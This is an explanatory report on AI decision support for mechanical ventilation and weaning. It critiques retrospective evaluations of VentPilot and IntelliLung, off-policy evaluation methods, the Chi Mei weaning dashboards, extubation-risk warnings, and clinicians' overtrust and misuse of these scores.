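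Chang and Kuo's benchmark is circular in another way. They did not train their policies inside the simulator, but they rewarded the policies for meeting a set of extubation criteria and then measured success by the same criteria. A high success rate therefore shows that the policies learned what they were rewarded for. Among severely ill simulated patients, a policy trained only to imitate physicians had a 92% success rate, compared with 95% for the best policies and 39% for the "physician policy". The imitator picks a likely action for each patient instead of drawing one at random, as the "physician policy" does. Removing that randomness probably explains most of the apparent advantage over doctors, and reinforcement learning added three percentage points.

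## VentPilot and the attempt to prove benefit from old records

VentPilot, like IntelliLung, recommends ventilator settings. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University trained it by offline reinforcement learning and published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. The main result is that patients whose care resembled VentPilot's advice had several more ventilator-free days than other patients. Doctors can interpret this measure more easily than points of reward. But the team was comparing old records, and the doctors who treated these patients had never seen the advice.

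### Two hospitals and two differences

Azra Bihorac, whose own research group works on such methods, discusses the VentPilot study in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 used to develop the system, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic for external validation. In each validation cohort, the researchers ran a weighted comparison between patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice and those whose care was further from it. The closer group had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic.

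The larger figure comes from the smaller cohort, as Bihorac points out. If ventilator-free days have a standard deviation of 10 days and each cohort splits into equal halves, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.3 days in Seoul and ±1.2 days at Mayo Clinic. Weighting would widen both margins. On these assumptions, the underlying difference could easily be the same at both hospitals, at three or four days, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

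Such a gap is large for this field. In Cochrane's review of randomised trials, automated systems shortened ventilation for adults by an average of 1.7 days, and in the ACTiVE trial, median ventilator-free days differed by only 0.4 between the two groups. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the patients, though VentPilot could be better than all of those systems.

The team also built the preferences of intensivists (intensive care doctors) into the system. Preferences are one way around the problem of choosing reward weights by hand. Methods vary, but commonly doctors look at two courses of treatment, A and B, and choose one, and an algorithm then searches for scores r that make their choices probable:

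P(doctor prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a doctor prefers A is 73%. Doctors' answers can show how bad they consider a reintubation to be, which hospital records don't contain, but not whether the preferred treatment works better. Using these answers may also make the comparison of outcomes harder to interpret, because a policy that follows intensivists' preferences will tend to agree with the care given by experienced intensivists, whose patients may do well for reasons unrelated to the ventilator settings.

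### Why patients who match the advice may do better anyway

Bihorac's main objection is that doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient's illness is easier to manage. This confounding also affected the 2017 comparison by agreement. A patient recovering smoothly from pneumonia needs little oxygen and low pressures, so nearly any doctor or policy would choose similar settings. They are much more likely to disagree about a patient with stiff lungs and a failing heart.

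Suppose easy patients average 24 ventilator-free days and hard patients 12, whatever the advice. If 70% of the agreeing group are easy, that group averages 0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 12 = 20.4 days. If 40% of the other group are easy, it averages 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 12 = 16.8 days. The groups differ by 3.6 days although the advice has no effect.

Weighting can correct this if the records show which patients are easy. If each group has 500 patients, there are 550 easy and 450 hard patients altogether. The agreeing group has 350 easy patients, who each count as 550/350 = 1.57 patients, and 150 hard patients, who each count as 450/150 = 3. The analyst does the same for the other group. Both groups then represent the same mix of easy and hard patients and average 18.6 days, so the false difference disappears.

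Usually the records contain only imperfect signs of how ill a patient is. Suppose the analyst has to weight by a blood test that classifies 80% of easy patients and 80% of hard patients correctly:

| Weighting | Easy patients, agreeing group | Easy patients, other group | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 3.6 days |
| By true type | 55% | 55% | 0 days |
| By a test that is 80% accurate | 65% | 45% | 2.4 days |

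Weighting by a test that is right four times out of five removes only a third of the error. Real studies can weight by many variables at once, which together may do much better. Weighting also becomes unstable when very few patients of some type received care close to the advice. If two out of 100 very ill patients did, each counts as 50 patients, and one unexpected recovery can change the result.

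If easy and hard patients differ by 12 days, as in the example, the share of easy patients would still have to differ by 26 percentage points after weighting for confounding alone to produce the 3.1 days at Mayo Clinic, and by 42 points to produce the 5.0 days in Seoul. Those are large imbalances, but a small real benefit combined with a moderate imbalance would also fit the figures. The result from the second hospital doesn't rule out confounding, because doctors at both hospitals may treat easy patients in similar ways, which would create the same bias in both cohorts.

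*ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide to AI studies for clinicians, describes a more general measure called the E-value. It is the strength that an unrecorded factor would need, in its links to both the treatment and the outcome, to produce an entire association by itself. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The guide's example is a learned policy for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Using the records of more than 14,000 patients, its developers projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if the policy had guided treatment. For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Taking the square root of 1/0.81 gives RR = 1.11, and so E = 1.46. A factor linked to both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole projected reduction.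 A doctor's bedside impression that a patient is rallying could well be linked that strongly to both.

The patient's condition also changes over the days in which agreement with the policy is measured, partly because of the settings. Suppose doctors lower the PEEP of the man with pneumonia on day two, as the policy would, and his lungs are better on day three as a result. Adjusting for his condition on day three removes part of the benefit of the earlier decision, but ignoring it makes the doctors' choices that day appear unrelated to how he was doing. The standard solution is to calculate a weight at every step, using only what was known by then, and multiply the weights together.

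### Weighting whole stays

Importance weighting, one of the two main kinds of off-policy evaluation, is based on the same multiplication. Off-policy evaluation is meant to estimate what would happen if staff followed the policy throughout. Comparing patients by agreement only shows how outcomes varied with how closely care matched the advice.

Let b(a|s) be the probability that clinicians choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the policy chooses it. The weight of one patient's stay is the product of the ratios at all its steps:

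ρ = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] × …

If G is the total reward of a stay and there are n stays, the estimated value of the policy is

V = (1/n) × Σ ρG

A fixed policy always makes the same recommendation in the same state, so π is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. If the clinician departed from the policy's recommendation even once during a stay, the weight of the whole stay is zero.

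Suppose clinicians choose the recommended action 90% of the time, independently in each hour. The chance that a stay matches the policy for all 72 hours is 0.9⁷² = 0.0005, or about one in 2,000. Among 1,011 patients, as in the Mayo Clinic cohort, about 0.5 matching stays are expected. There is a 60% chance that no stay matches, which makes the estimate zero. If one stay matches, its weight is 1/0.9⁷², or about 1,970. If that patient had 20 ventilator-free days, the estimate is 1,970 × 20/1,011 = 39 days, which is impossible within a 28-day period. If the true value is 20 days, the estimates would average 20 over many repetitions of the study, but each one would be badly wrong.

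Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate within the possible range, but one patient's record can still determine it. Prasad and colleagues had this problem with their policy that penalised only ventilator time, whose effective sample size was 2.0.

Real decisions are correlated from hour to hour, because a doctor who agrees with the policy at noon will probably still agree at one o'clock. More stays would therefore match than in this example, mainly those of stable patients whose settings hardly needed changing. Longer steps would also increase the number of matches. With four-hour steps and the same 90% agreement, about 150 of the 1,011 stays would match, but the evaluation would miss any change that staff reversed within four hours. Analysts can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. Or they can evaluate a softened policy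 that sometimes picks its second choice, although this is not the policy a hospital would install.

Analysts also have to estimate the probabilities b, which they do from the same records. If the true probability is 90% per hour and their model gives 92%, the weight over 72 hours is off by a factor of (0.92/0.90)⁷², or almost five.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The VentPilot team used the other main method, fitted Q-evaluation. It resembles the fitted Q-iteration of the 2017 weaning policy, but it estimates the value of a given policy and doesn't look for a better one. In round k, the target for each recorded step is

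Qₖ(s, a) ← r + γ · Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′))

Only the last term changes. It now uses π(s′), the action the policy would take next, instead of the action with the highest estimate. After the final round K, the policy's value is the average of Q_K(s₁, π(s₁)) over the patients' first recorded states.

This method can use every recorded hour, including those from stays where treatment later departs from the policy, so its estimates vary much less from sample to sample than those from importance weighting. But like fitted Q-iteration, it has to estimate the value of actions that clinicians rarely took from little data, and small errors add up over a stay. If each step's estimate is too high by 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour, the total error can reach 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points. Such errors are especially likely to inflate the estimated value of a policy that training has steered towards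 overrated actions.

This analysis gave VentPilot's policy a higher value than the clinicians' observed behaviour. Bihorac stresses that this is a separate result, measured in units of the study's reward, and is not the source of the 5.0-day figure. The two results also support each other less than they might seem to, because both depend on the same records. If doctors chose a setting because of a factor missing from those records, both analyses would attribute that factor's effect to the setting.

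VentAI had produced a similar pair of results five years earlier. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine et al., 2021) estimated its return at 83.3 on the main dataset and 84.1 on a second one, compared with 51.1 for standard care. The second dataset shows that the estimate was stable, but it could not reveal a bias common to both datasets. VentAI also changed the ventilator settings consistently more often than clinicians did, so few recorded stays can have matched its recommendations for long. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) was another retrospective study and also called for prospective trials.

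### Better checks on the same records

Evaluators can check a policy by scoring it with rewards other than the one used to train it. Dutch researchers call this cross off-policy evaluation and have applied it to ventilator settings for covid-19 patients. It would reveal the problem in the earlier example, where a policy with 25 deaths per 100 patients scored 16.1 ventilator-free days and one with 20 deaths scored 16.0. If the evaluator also subtracts ten points for each death, the scores become 13.6 and 14.0, and the order reverses. A policy that scores well under only one set of weights depends heavily on the judgment behind those weights, which someone should defend openly.

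The same researchers used policy restriction, which blocks potentially hazardous actions regardless of their estimated value. For example, a designer could forbid cutting pressure support by more than 2 cmH2O per hour. Support for the man with pneumonia could then not drop from 14 to 5 cmH2O in one step. Restriction also helps the evaluation if it limits the policy to actions that clinicians often took, because there are more records to judge it by. The evaluation has to cover the restricted policy, since that is the one patients would get. Like the conservative penalty, a restriction based on common practice also limits the use of unusual actions that would help.

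Matching makes the evidence easier to inspect. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) develops it as an alternative to estimates that vary too much or that nobody can examine. Matching generally means finding similar patients who actually received the recommended setting and seeing how they did. If the policy advises a PEEP of 5 for the man with pneumonia, the evaluator might find 40 patients with similar oxygen levels and breathing rates whose doctors chose 5. A clinician reviewing those cases could notice that most of the patients were awake, while he is not. If there are only two similar patients, the lack of evidence is obvious, whereas a neural network would return an estimate either way.

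Lee and colleagues tested their approach on MIMIC-III with a decision-tree policy, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The tree performed about as well as the best deep learning methods and better than simple imitation of clinicians. It would also restore some of the transparency of SmartCare's rules. But matching, like the other methods, cannot account for facts missing from the records, such as the strength of a patient's cough.

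Bihorac also discusses a review of offline reinforcement learning for mechanical heart support, which warns that old records may contain information that was unavailable when the doctor had to decide. A laboratory result may be recorded with the time the blood was drawn, even though the ward received it an hour later. Running the system on live data can fully rule out this problem, which no statistical check on a finished dataset can do.

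### Silent running

In silent running, a system receives live patient data and stores its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. IntelliLung's current study works this way. Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) published its protocol in September. The study covers adults who are likely to need more than 24 hours of ventilation, in four intensive care units in Dresden, Sabadell, Madrid and Warsaw. Because the advice cannot affect treatment, the investigators can include groups that ventilation studies often leave out, such as pregnant patients.

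The study uses FactoredCQL, which the developers trained on 22 April 2025, rather than HybridIQL, the version they later thought clinicians were more likely to adopt. Live use will test whether FactoredCQL still gives stable and plausible advice when values arrive late, are missing or come from unfamiliar equipment.

The main outcome, agreement with the staff's settings, depends partly on how wide the recommended ranges are. PEEP averaged 6.6 cmH2O in the training data, and a system that always recommended a range around that value would often match the staff's setting without using any information about the patient. Theilen and colleagues set no level of agreement that would count as success, and they do not treat doctors' choices as a gold standard. But a hospital using silent running as a safety check would need to decide beforehand which results should stop the project, such as a certain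 number of recommendations that two independent specialists consider dangerous.

The time between the system proposing a change and staff making the same change is a secondary outcome that may be more informative for weaning. If the system proposes less support at 6 a.m. and staff reduce it at noon without trouble, the patient may have been ready six hours earlier, although the data again cannot show exactly when he became ready.

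The investigators will also compare deaths and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement. This repeats the VentPilot comparison with newer data but has the same confounding. Theilen and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. They state that the study does not test whether the advice helps patients and that doing so will require later interventional trials.

### Supervised use and a randomised trial

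After silent running, a hospital can show the advice to clinicians, who remain free to reject it. Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues (2024) prospectively studied weaning advice in *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*. When staff reject a recommendation, they can record why. If they often write "too much mucus", the developers have found a variable that their policy lacks. But a comparison with last year's patients would be unreliable, since the patients, the staff and the amount of attention may all have changed.

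Random assignment deals with confounding directly. With 500 patients in each group and equal numbers of easy and hard patients overall, the shares of easy patients in the two groups would typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. In the earlier example, that imbalance would produce a difference of 0.4 days between the groups. Random assignment limits imbalances in unrecorded characteristics in the same way.

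The size of the trial depends on the effect it is meant to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ days, the usual formula for the number of patients per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/δ²

A trial would need about 330 patients in total to detect an effect the size of VentPilot's 3.1 days, assuming a standard deviation of 10 days. It would need more than 3,100 to detect a one-day effect, which would still matter to patients. Trials also measure the effect of offering advice, which is smaller if clinicians ignore some of it. In a randomised trial of a ventilation adviser built on a physiological model, clinicians applied about 60% of the advice, and the main outcome, driving pressure, did not differ significantly between the groups. If 60% uptake cut a true effect of 3.1 days to 1.9, a VentPilot trial would need about 900 patients.

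Doctors who see the advice for one patient may also treat control patients the same way, which would hide a real benefit. Assigning whole units to advice or usual care reduces this problem but requires more patients. For a weaning policy, investigators should report deaths and reintubations separately from ventilator-free days. They should also describe how often staff in the control group checked patients for readiness, since the SmartCare trials suggest that this can determine the result.

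At least one such trial has been registered. The rationale in *Machine Learning Ventilator Decision System VS. Standard Controlled Ventilation* (2022) closely follows the wording of VentAI's abstract, which suggests that the system uses the same kind of policy. Another copy of the entry, *machine learning ventilator decision system vs standard controlled ventilation*, gives a target of 300 adults in two randomised groups but no trial locations. It also lists the decision system as the treatment in both groups, presumably by mistake. If the outcome were ventilator-free days, a trial of 300 patients would be large enough to detect a difference of about 3.2 days but could easily miss a smaller one.

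Theilen and colleagues describe the IntelliLung study as the first to validate an AI adviser on ventilator settings in real time at the bedside. If they are right, no learned policy of this kind has yet completed a randomised trial. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned multicentre randomised trial of computer advice for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammatory lung injury. Such feedback can come from fixed rules, so a clear benefit would not necessarily support a policy learned from records.

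## How clinicians use, overtrust and misuse weaning advice

Some hospitals already show staff weaning advice that is not supported by a randomised trial. Their tools are simpler than VentPilot or IntelliLung. They estimate how likely a patient is to come off the ventilator by a certain time, and clinicians decide how to act on the estimate. Much of the risk therefore comes from how clinicians interpret and use it.

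### Two dashboards in Tainan

Chi Mei Medical Center, a large hospital in Tainan, Taiwan, has put two such tools into use. Liao, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Development of an Interactive AI System for the Optimal Timing Prediction of Successful Weaning*, describe the one for its respiratory care centre, which takes patients who have spent more than 21 days on a ventilator. They trained it on 670 patients. Staff see a list of patients, each with a row of coloured balls, one for each day, showing the probability of successful weaning. Success means five days in a row off the ventilator. Death or a move to a long-term ventilator ward counts as failure.

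Staff can also open an interactive page, change a patient's values and see a new probability. In one example, changing the inspired oxygen from 30% to 25%, PEEP from 8 to 5 cmH2O and the number of T-piece trials from none to three raises the probability from 32% to 51%. Liao and colleagues suggest that the team could strengthen the patient's rehabilitation, run the trials and lower the oxygen as soon as possible.

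The model cannot support that plan. Patients who weaned had an average of 3.6 T-piece trials and the others had 1.9, but doctors offer trials mainly to patients who look strong enough, so the count partly reflects strength. Ordering three trials for a weak patient would not give him a strong patient's chances. Turning down the oxygen likewise changes a model input without healing the lungs. This is the same confounding as in the VentPilot comparison, except that here a clinician can act on it immediately.

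Chi Mei's other dashboard, described in *An artificial intelligence system to predict the optimal timing for mechanical ventilation weaning* (Liu, Hung and colleagues, 2022), is for intensive care. It splits weaning into two stages. In the first, the ventilator switches from controlling the patient's breathing to supporting the patient's own breaths. In the second, the patient comes off the ventilator for at least 48 hours. For each stage, 11 models estimate the patient's chance of completing it by different deadlines, and the screen updates every hour without manual data entry. The dashboard gave one patient, who had spent 51 hours in support mode, a 33% chance of coming off within 72 hours, which Liu and colleagues took as advice not to wean him yet.

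The probability that a patient will wean by a certain time is easy to misread as the probability that the patient is ready now. Liu and colleagues looked back at three patients who had weaned after 144, 216 and 242 hours. Using data from hour 48, the 48-hour model gave each of them less than a 50% chance of weaning, while the 264-hour model gave them 95%, 79% and 61%. Liu and colleagues call the 264-hour model's predictions incorrect because none of the three was ready at hour 48. But that model predicts weaning within 264 hours (11 days), and all three did wean by then. If the model's own developers can make this mistake, doctors using it could too.

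The percentages may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues chose their models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who weans above one who does not, and their best models scored between 0.84 and 0.95. Halving all of a model's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged, but clinicians following a rule such as "try weaning above 50%" would then hold back nearly everyone. Both Chi Mei teams also added artificial cases of the rarer outcome to their training data, which can distort the probabilities. Before using a threshold, a unit should check that about 60 of every 100 patients with a score of 60% wean. Liao and colleagues mention both 50% and 60% as their threshold, and the patient in their interactive example passes only the lower one.

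In *Explainable machine learning approach to predict extubation in critically ill ventilated patients*, Pai, Su and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 5,940 patients in Taichung to predict whether clinicians would extubate a patient the next day. They propose using it as an automatic daily screen for breathing trials. They chose to predict extubation because the records show it clearly, whereas the results of breathing trials are often ambiguous. The AUC was 0.92, and the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies well. A high score means that doctors in Taichung usually extubated similar patients, but not that those patients did well or that the doctors acted in time.

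### Before and after the launch

Both Chi Mei teams compared patients from before and after the dashboards came into use. In the respiratory care centre, the average time successfully weaned patients had spent intubated fell from 16.7 days in early 2020 to 16.2 days in early 2021, and the success rate rose from 67.1% to 70.2%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model helped patients wean earlier, but they report no significance test. With 57 patients in one period and 58 in the other, the margin of error on the change in success rate would be about ±17 percentage points.

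Liu and colleagues compared one intensive care ward between July and November 2019 with the same ward in the same months of 2020. Average intubation time fell from 178.0 to 156.6 hours, and they state in the abstract that the models could shorten it by 21 hours. However, the difference was not significant (P = 0.300), and the spread within each group suggests that the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 67 hours to an increase of 24 hours. Two patients in each period failed extubation, too few to support the claim that safety was not compromised.

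Even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the dashboard, because the covid-19 pandemic began between the two periods and may have changed both the patients and the staffing. The comparison of hours also covers only patients who weaned successfully and leaves out those who had a tracheostomy or moved to the respiratory care ward, who are often the slowest to wean. If doctors performed a few more tracheostomies in 2020, the average would fall without anyone weaning sooner. Some of the "with AI" patients may also have been treated before the dashboard's launch, because Liu and colleagues describe it as having been online for nearly two years around the time of a staff survey in October 2022.

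Eight of the unit's ten physicians answered that survey. They rated the tool's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5, but two seldom used it, and one of these commented that experienced physicians hardly need it. *The intervention of artificial intelligence to improve the weaning outcomes* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later Chi Mei evaluation, also reports better outcomes with the tool, but it too is retrospective, and its comparison group had only 43 patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* nevertheless includes the 2022 system in its section on weaning.

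The closest thing to a randomised trial of learned weaning advice is a Canadian trial of Extubation Advisor. This tool estimates the risk of extubation failure from how much a patient's breathing rate varies during a spontaneous breathing trial, and adds a checklist and suggestions for lowering the risk. According to the University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care*, low variability was the best predictor of failure in a study of more than 700 patients. The team has since completed a randomised trial with 100 patients in ten centres to test whether such a study is feasible, and has applied for funding for a larger one. With 50 patients per group and a failure rate of 14%, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates would be about ±14 percentage points, so the completed trial could hardly have shown a benefit.

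Other randomised trials have tested computer advice that is not learned from records. Vizcaychipi and colleagues assigned patients in five British units to usual care or to advice on ventilator settings from a system called BEACON. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reported a trial of 248 children with severe lung injury, which tested a tool that recommends changes to keep the settings within a target range. The tool cut median weaning time from about 25 hours to two (1.04 days to 0.09). Such a large effect makes computer advice on weaning worth pursuing, but it does not apply to a model that predicts extubation failure in adults.

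### When a warning should delay extubation

A prediction can also prolong ventilation if staff keep the tube in because of a warning. At the October 2026 annual meeting of the American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST), researchers presented a model that rated 18.7% of extubated adults as high-risk although they met the usual low-risk criteria. In *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high in 18.7%*, Hornick (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Jeril Lasington, as saying that patients who pass a breathing trial are not all equally safe to extubate.

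This is surely true, but the 18.7% does not show that the model can identify which patients are at risk, because a model that flagged patients at random could produce the same figure. To judge the model, we need to know how many of the flagged patients failed and whether waiting would have helped them.

Let p be the failure rate among flagged patients, and r the share of those failures that one more day on the ventilator would prevent. Let R be the number of extra ventilator days that clinicians would accept to avoid one reintubation. A day's delay is worthwhile if p × r × R is more than 1, so the failure rate has to exceed

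p = 1/(r × R)

For the man with pneumonia, whose risk falls from 20% to 12% in a day, r is 40%. The table gives the failure rate above which a day's delay would be justified. The inputs are invented.

| Failures prevented by a day's wait | R = 5 days | R = 10 days | R = 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

In the middle case in the table, the model flags 187 of 1,000 extubated patients. If 25% of those flagged fail extubation, there are 47 failures. Delaying extubation by a day for all 187 adds 187 days of ventilation and prevents about 19 reintubations, or one for every ten added days. The other 140 flagged patients would have been extubated successfully without the delay. If flagged patients failed no more often than extubated patients in WEAN SAFE, 13.7% of whom needed reintubation, the delay would be justified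 only if R were high or waiting were very effective at preventing reintubation.

Researchers can count failures among flagged patients, since all of them were extubated, but they cannot estimate r from the same records because nobody delayed those extubations by a day. For a patient with permanent nerve damage to the throat, r may be close to zero, in which case even a very high failure rate would not justify waiting.

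Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework*, trained Chi Mei's newest model on 5,202 patients who had passed a breathing trial, 7.3% of whom failed extubation. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the rapid shallow breathing index, but only 23% of its failure warnings were correct. Chen and colleagues also tested a lower threshold, which warns about fewer patients. The table converts their results to 1,000 extubations, and the last column assumes that staff delay extubation by a day after every warning and that this prevents 40% of the failures.

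| Warn if predicted success is below | Correct warnings | False alarms | Failures missed | Days of delay per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 56 | 185 | 17 | 11 |
| 65% | 32 | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |

The lower threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than half of the failures. Which threshold is better depends on R and on what staff do after a warning. Instead of waiting, they could extubate on time and put the patient straight on preventive non-invasive ventilation, as the 2017 American guideline recommends for high-risk patients. After a false alarm, the patient would then spend some hours on a mask instead of another day intubated.

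Chen and colleagues count any non-invasive ventilation within 48 hours of extubation as a failure, so a patient who receives it as a precaution and recovers well is recorded as a failed extubation. The model may therefore have partly learned which patients the doctors were already worried about.

False alarms can also repeat for the same patient, because some patient characteristics don't change from day to day. These include a diagnosis of COPD and whether the patient came in through a medical or a surgical department, which is the second most important input in Chen and colleagues' model. If a ready patient had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm each morning, the average delay would be only a quarter of a day. Because the alarms are not independent, some patients could get a warning every morning while their breathing muscles weaken, which may lower their scores further. A unit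 that delays extubation because of a warning should set a limit in advance, for example one day, after which a senior doctor decides regardless of the score.

Too many false alarms can also lead staff to stop paying attention to warnings, which is called alert fatigue. Suppose doctors extubate patients despite the warnings, and 77% of those patients do well. The chance that a doctor's first five such patients all do well is 0.77⁵, or 27%. More than a quarter of these doctors would therefore see no bad outcome in their first five patients, and might conclude that the warnings are useless. Doctors who obey the warnings can't learn how accurate they are, because they never see what would have happened if they had extubated. Alert fatigue with weaning scores is foreseeable but has not been documented. However, an alert for another condition, acute kidney injury, is known to have worsened patients'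 outcomes in real use after performing well on old records.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gives that example and also reports an experiment on whether doctors notice dangerous advice. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw an AI system's advice on a screen, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the advised dose if a machine were about to give it.

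The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using an AI system. For two of the six patients, they made it unsafe by recommending extreme over- or underdosing. They always made the first patient's advice safe so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so they would have let about 13 of 76 go ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the abstract also includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. A senior would probably have caught the error, if one was free. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than seniors did (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gives such a tool to juniors at night also needs someone for them to call.

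Rejecting advice does not mean being unaffected by it. Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the screen. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as

(final dose − first dose)/(advised dose − first dose)

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although for fluids the shift was larger after safe advice.

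The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this was probably reasonable disagreement, since their own first doses varied widely for the same patient. But stopping safe advice reduces the benefit of a useful system. If 2% of a system's advice were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones.

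Doctors in a real unit would probably catch fewer unsafe recommendations. In the experiment, they had no time pressure, a third of the advice was unsafe, and they knew nobody had tested the system prospectively. After months of sensible advice from a hospital-approved product, a doctor has less reason to be on guard. Festor and colleagues add that their unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which may have made them easier to spot.

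Explanations are a popular remedy, and the screen showed four kinds with every recommendation: the advantage of the recommended dose over the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential cases from the training data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors, who wore eye-tracking glasses. The doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors rated the explanations fairly useful overall,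 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but did not look more at the ones they rated higher.

The doctors also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to disregard contrary information, or not to look for it, after accepting a computer's answer as correct. The doctors' failure to recheck fits this definition only partly, because they had just studied the chart and, without rereading it, rejected most of the unsafe advice. The clearest cases of automation bias are the few unsafe recommendations that they neither stopped nor referred to a senior colleague.

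Unsafe weaning advice would often be harder to recognise than an unsafe vasopressor dose. A dose several times too high looks wrong on the screen, but "ready for extubation" looks the same whether or not the patient can cough up mucus, so the clinician has to notice the problem at the bedside. Wrong advice to wait is even harder to recognise, because nothing dramatic follows from one more day on the ventilator and a doctor who accepts the advice is unlikely to face questions.

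Colleagues can sway a doctor toward or away from unsafe advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to change their decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed the unsafe dose. In a crowded unit, a colleague who needs the bed may be the one urging the doctor to trust the score.

### Using the score on the wrong patients

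The published evaluations of these tools report no deliberate misuse, so most of the cases below are foreseeable but undocumented. The simplest case is using a tool on patients its developers excluded.

A model trained on adults could mislead clinicians who use it on children. Chi Mei's models learned from patients aged 20 and over, whose breaths in support mode averaged nearly half a litre. A healthy eight-month-old might take 35 breaths a minute of 50 ml each, which gives a rapid shallow breathing index of 35/0.05 = 700, far above the adult limit of 105. An adult model would be calculating from values outside its training data, and might still display a precise-looking percentage. Children need their own models, such as those Edison Liu describes in *A dual-phase machine learning framework for paediatric ventilator liberation* for assessing the risk of extubation failure.

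The score is poorly suited to patients with a tracheostomy, who can come off the ventilator and keep the tube in the neck. If they tire, staff reconnect them. A failed attempt does much less harm than a failed extubation, so a warning based on the risk of reintubation would make staff too cautious. The respiratory care centre's model included such patients, but the Canadian tool's first evaluation did not. DecenTrialz's *Extubation Advisor*, a copy of the registry entry, also lists severe weakness, an earlier extubation during the same stay and expected withdrawal of life support among the exclusions. Doctors may most want a second opinion on these excluded patients, particularly those who have already failed once. The software could withhold the score for them, which would be safer than a warning in the manual.

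### Beds, staffing and payment

A score that ranks patients by readiness also ranks them by how soon they might free a bed. When a unit is full, extubating the highest-ranked patient first may be the least harmful choice available. The danger is that a manager could change the warning threshold in the settings to free beds, and doctors would see fewer warnings without knowing why. In the example based on Chen and colleagues' model, for every 1,000 patients, changing the threshold from 85% to 65% cuts warnings from 241 to 44 and raises missed failures from 17 to 41. A hospital can guard against such changes by treating the threshold as a clinical decision and naming someone responsible for it.

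Liao and colleagues have already proposed that if their system classifies a patient as unsuitable for weaning, staff could increase rehabilitation, review nutrition or transfer the patient to a long-term care facility. The first two would improve the patient's chance of being weaned. A transfer could reduce it if the facility has fewer therapists and tries weaning less often. If the patient then stays on the ventilator, the forecast will appear correct even though the transfer may have contributed to the outcome.

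Using weaning predictions to set staffing levels or performance targets is a foreseeable misuse. Suppose ten ventilated patients each have a 60% chance of leaving the ventilator by tomorrow. A manager might expect six to leave and schedule nurses for the other four. Even if the probabilities are accurate and the patients' outcomes are independent, five or fewer will leave on 37% of such days, and the unit will be short of staff. A target for the time between a high score and extubation would also do harm, because it would make a nurse look slow for rightly keeping the tube in a patient with thick mucus.

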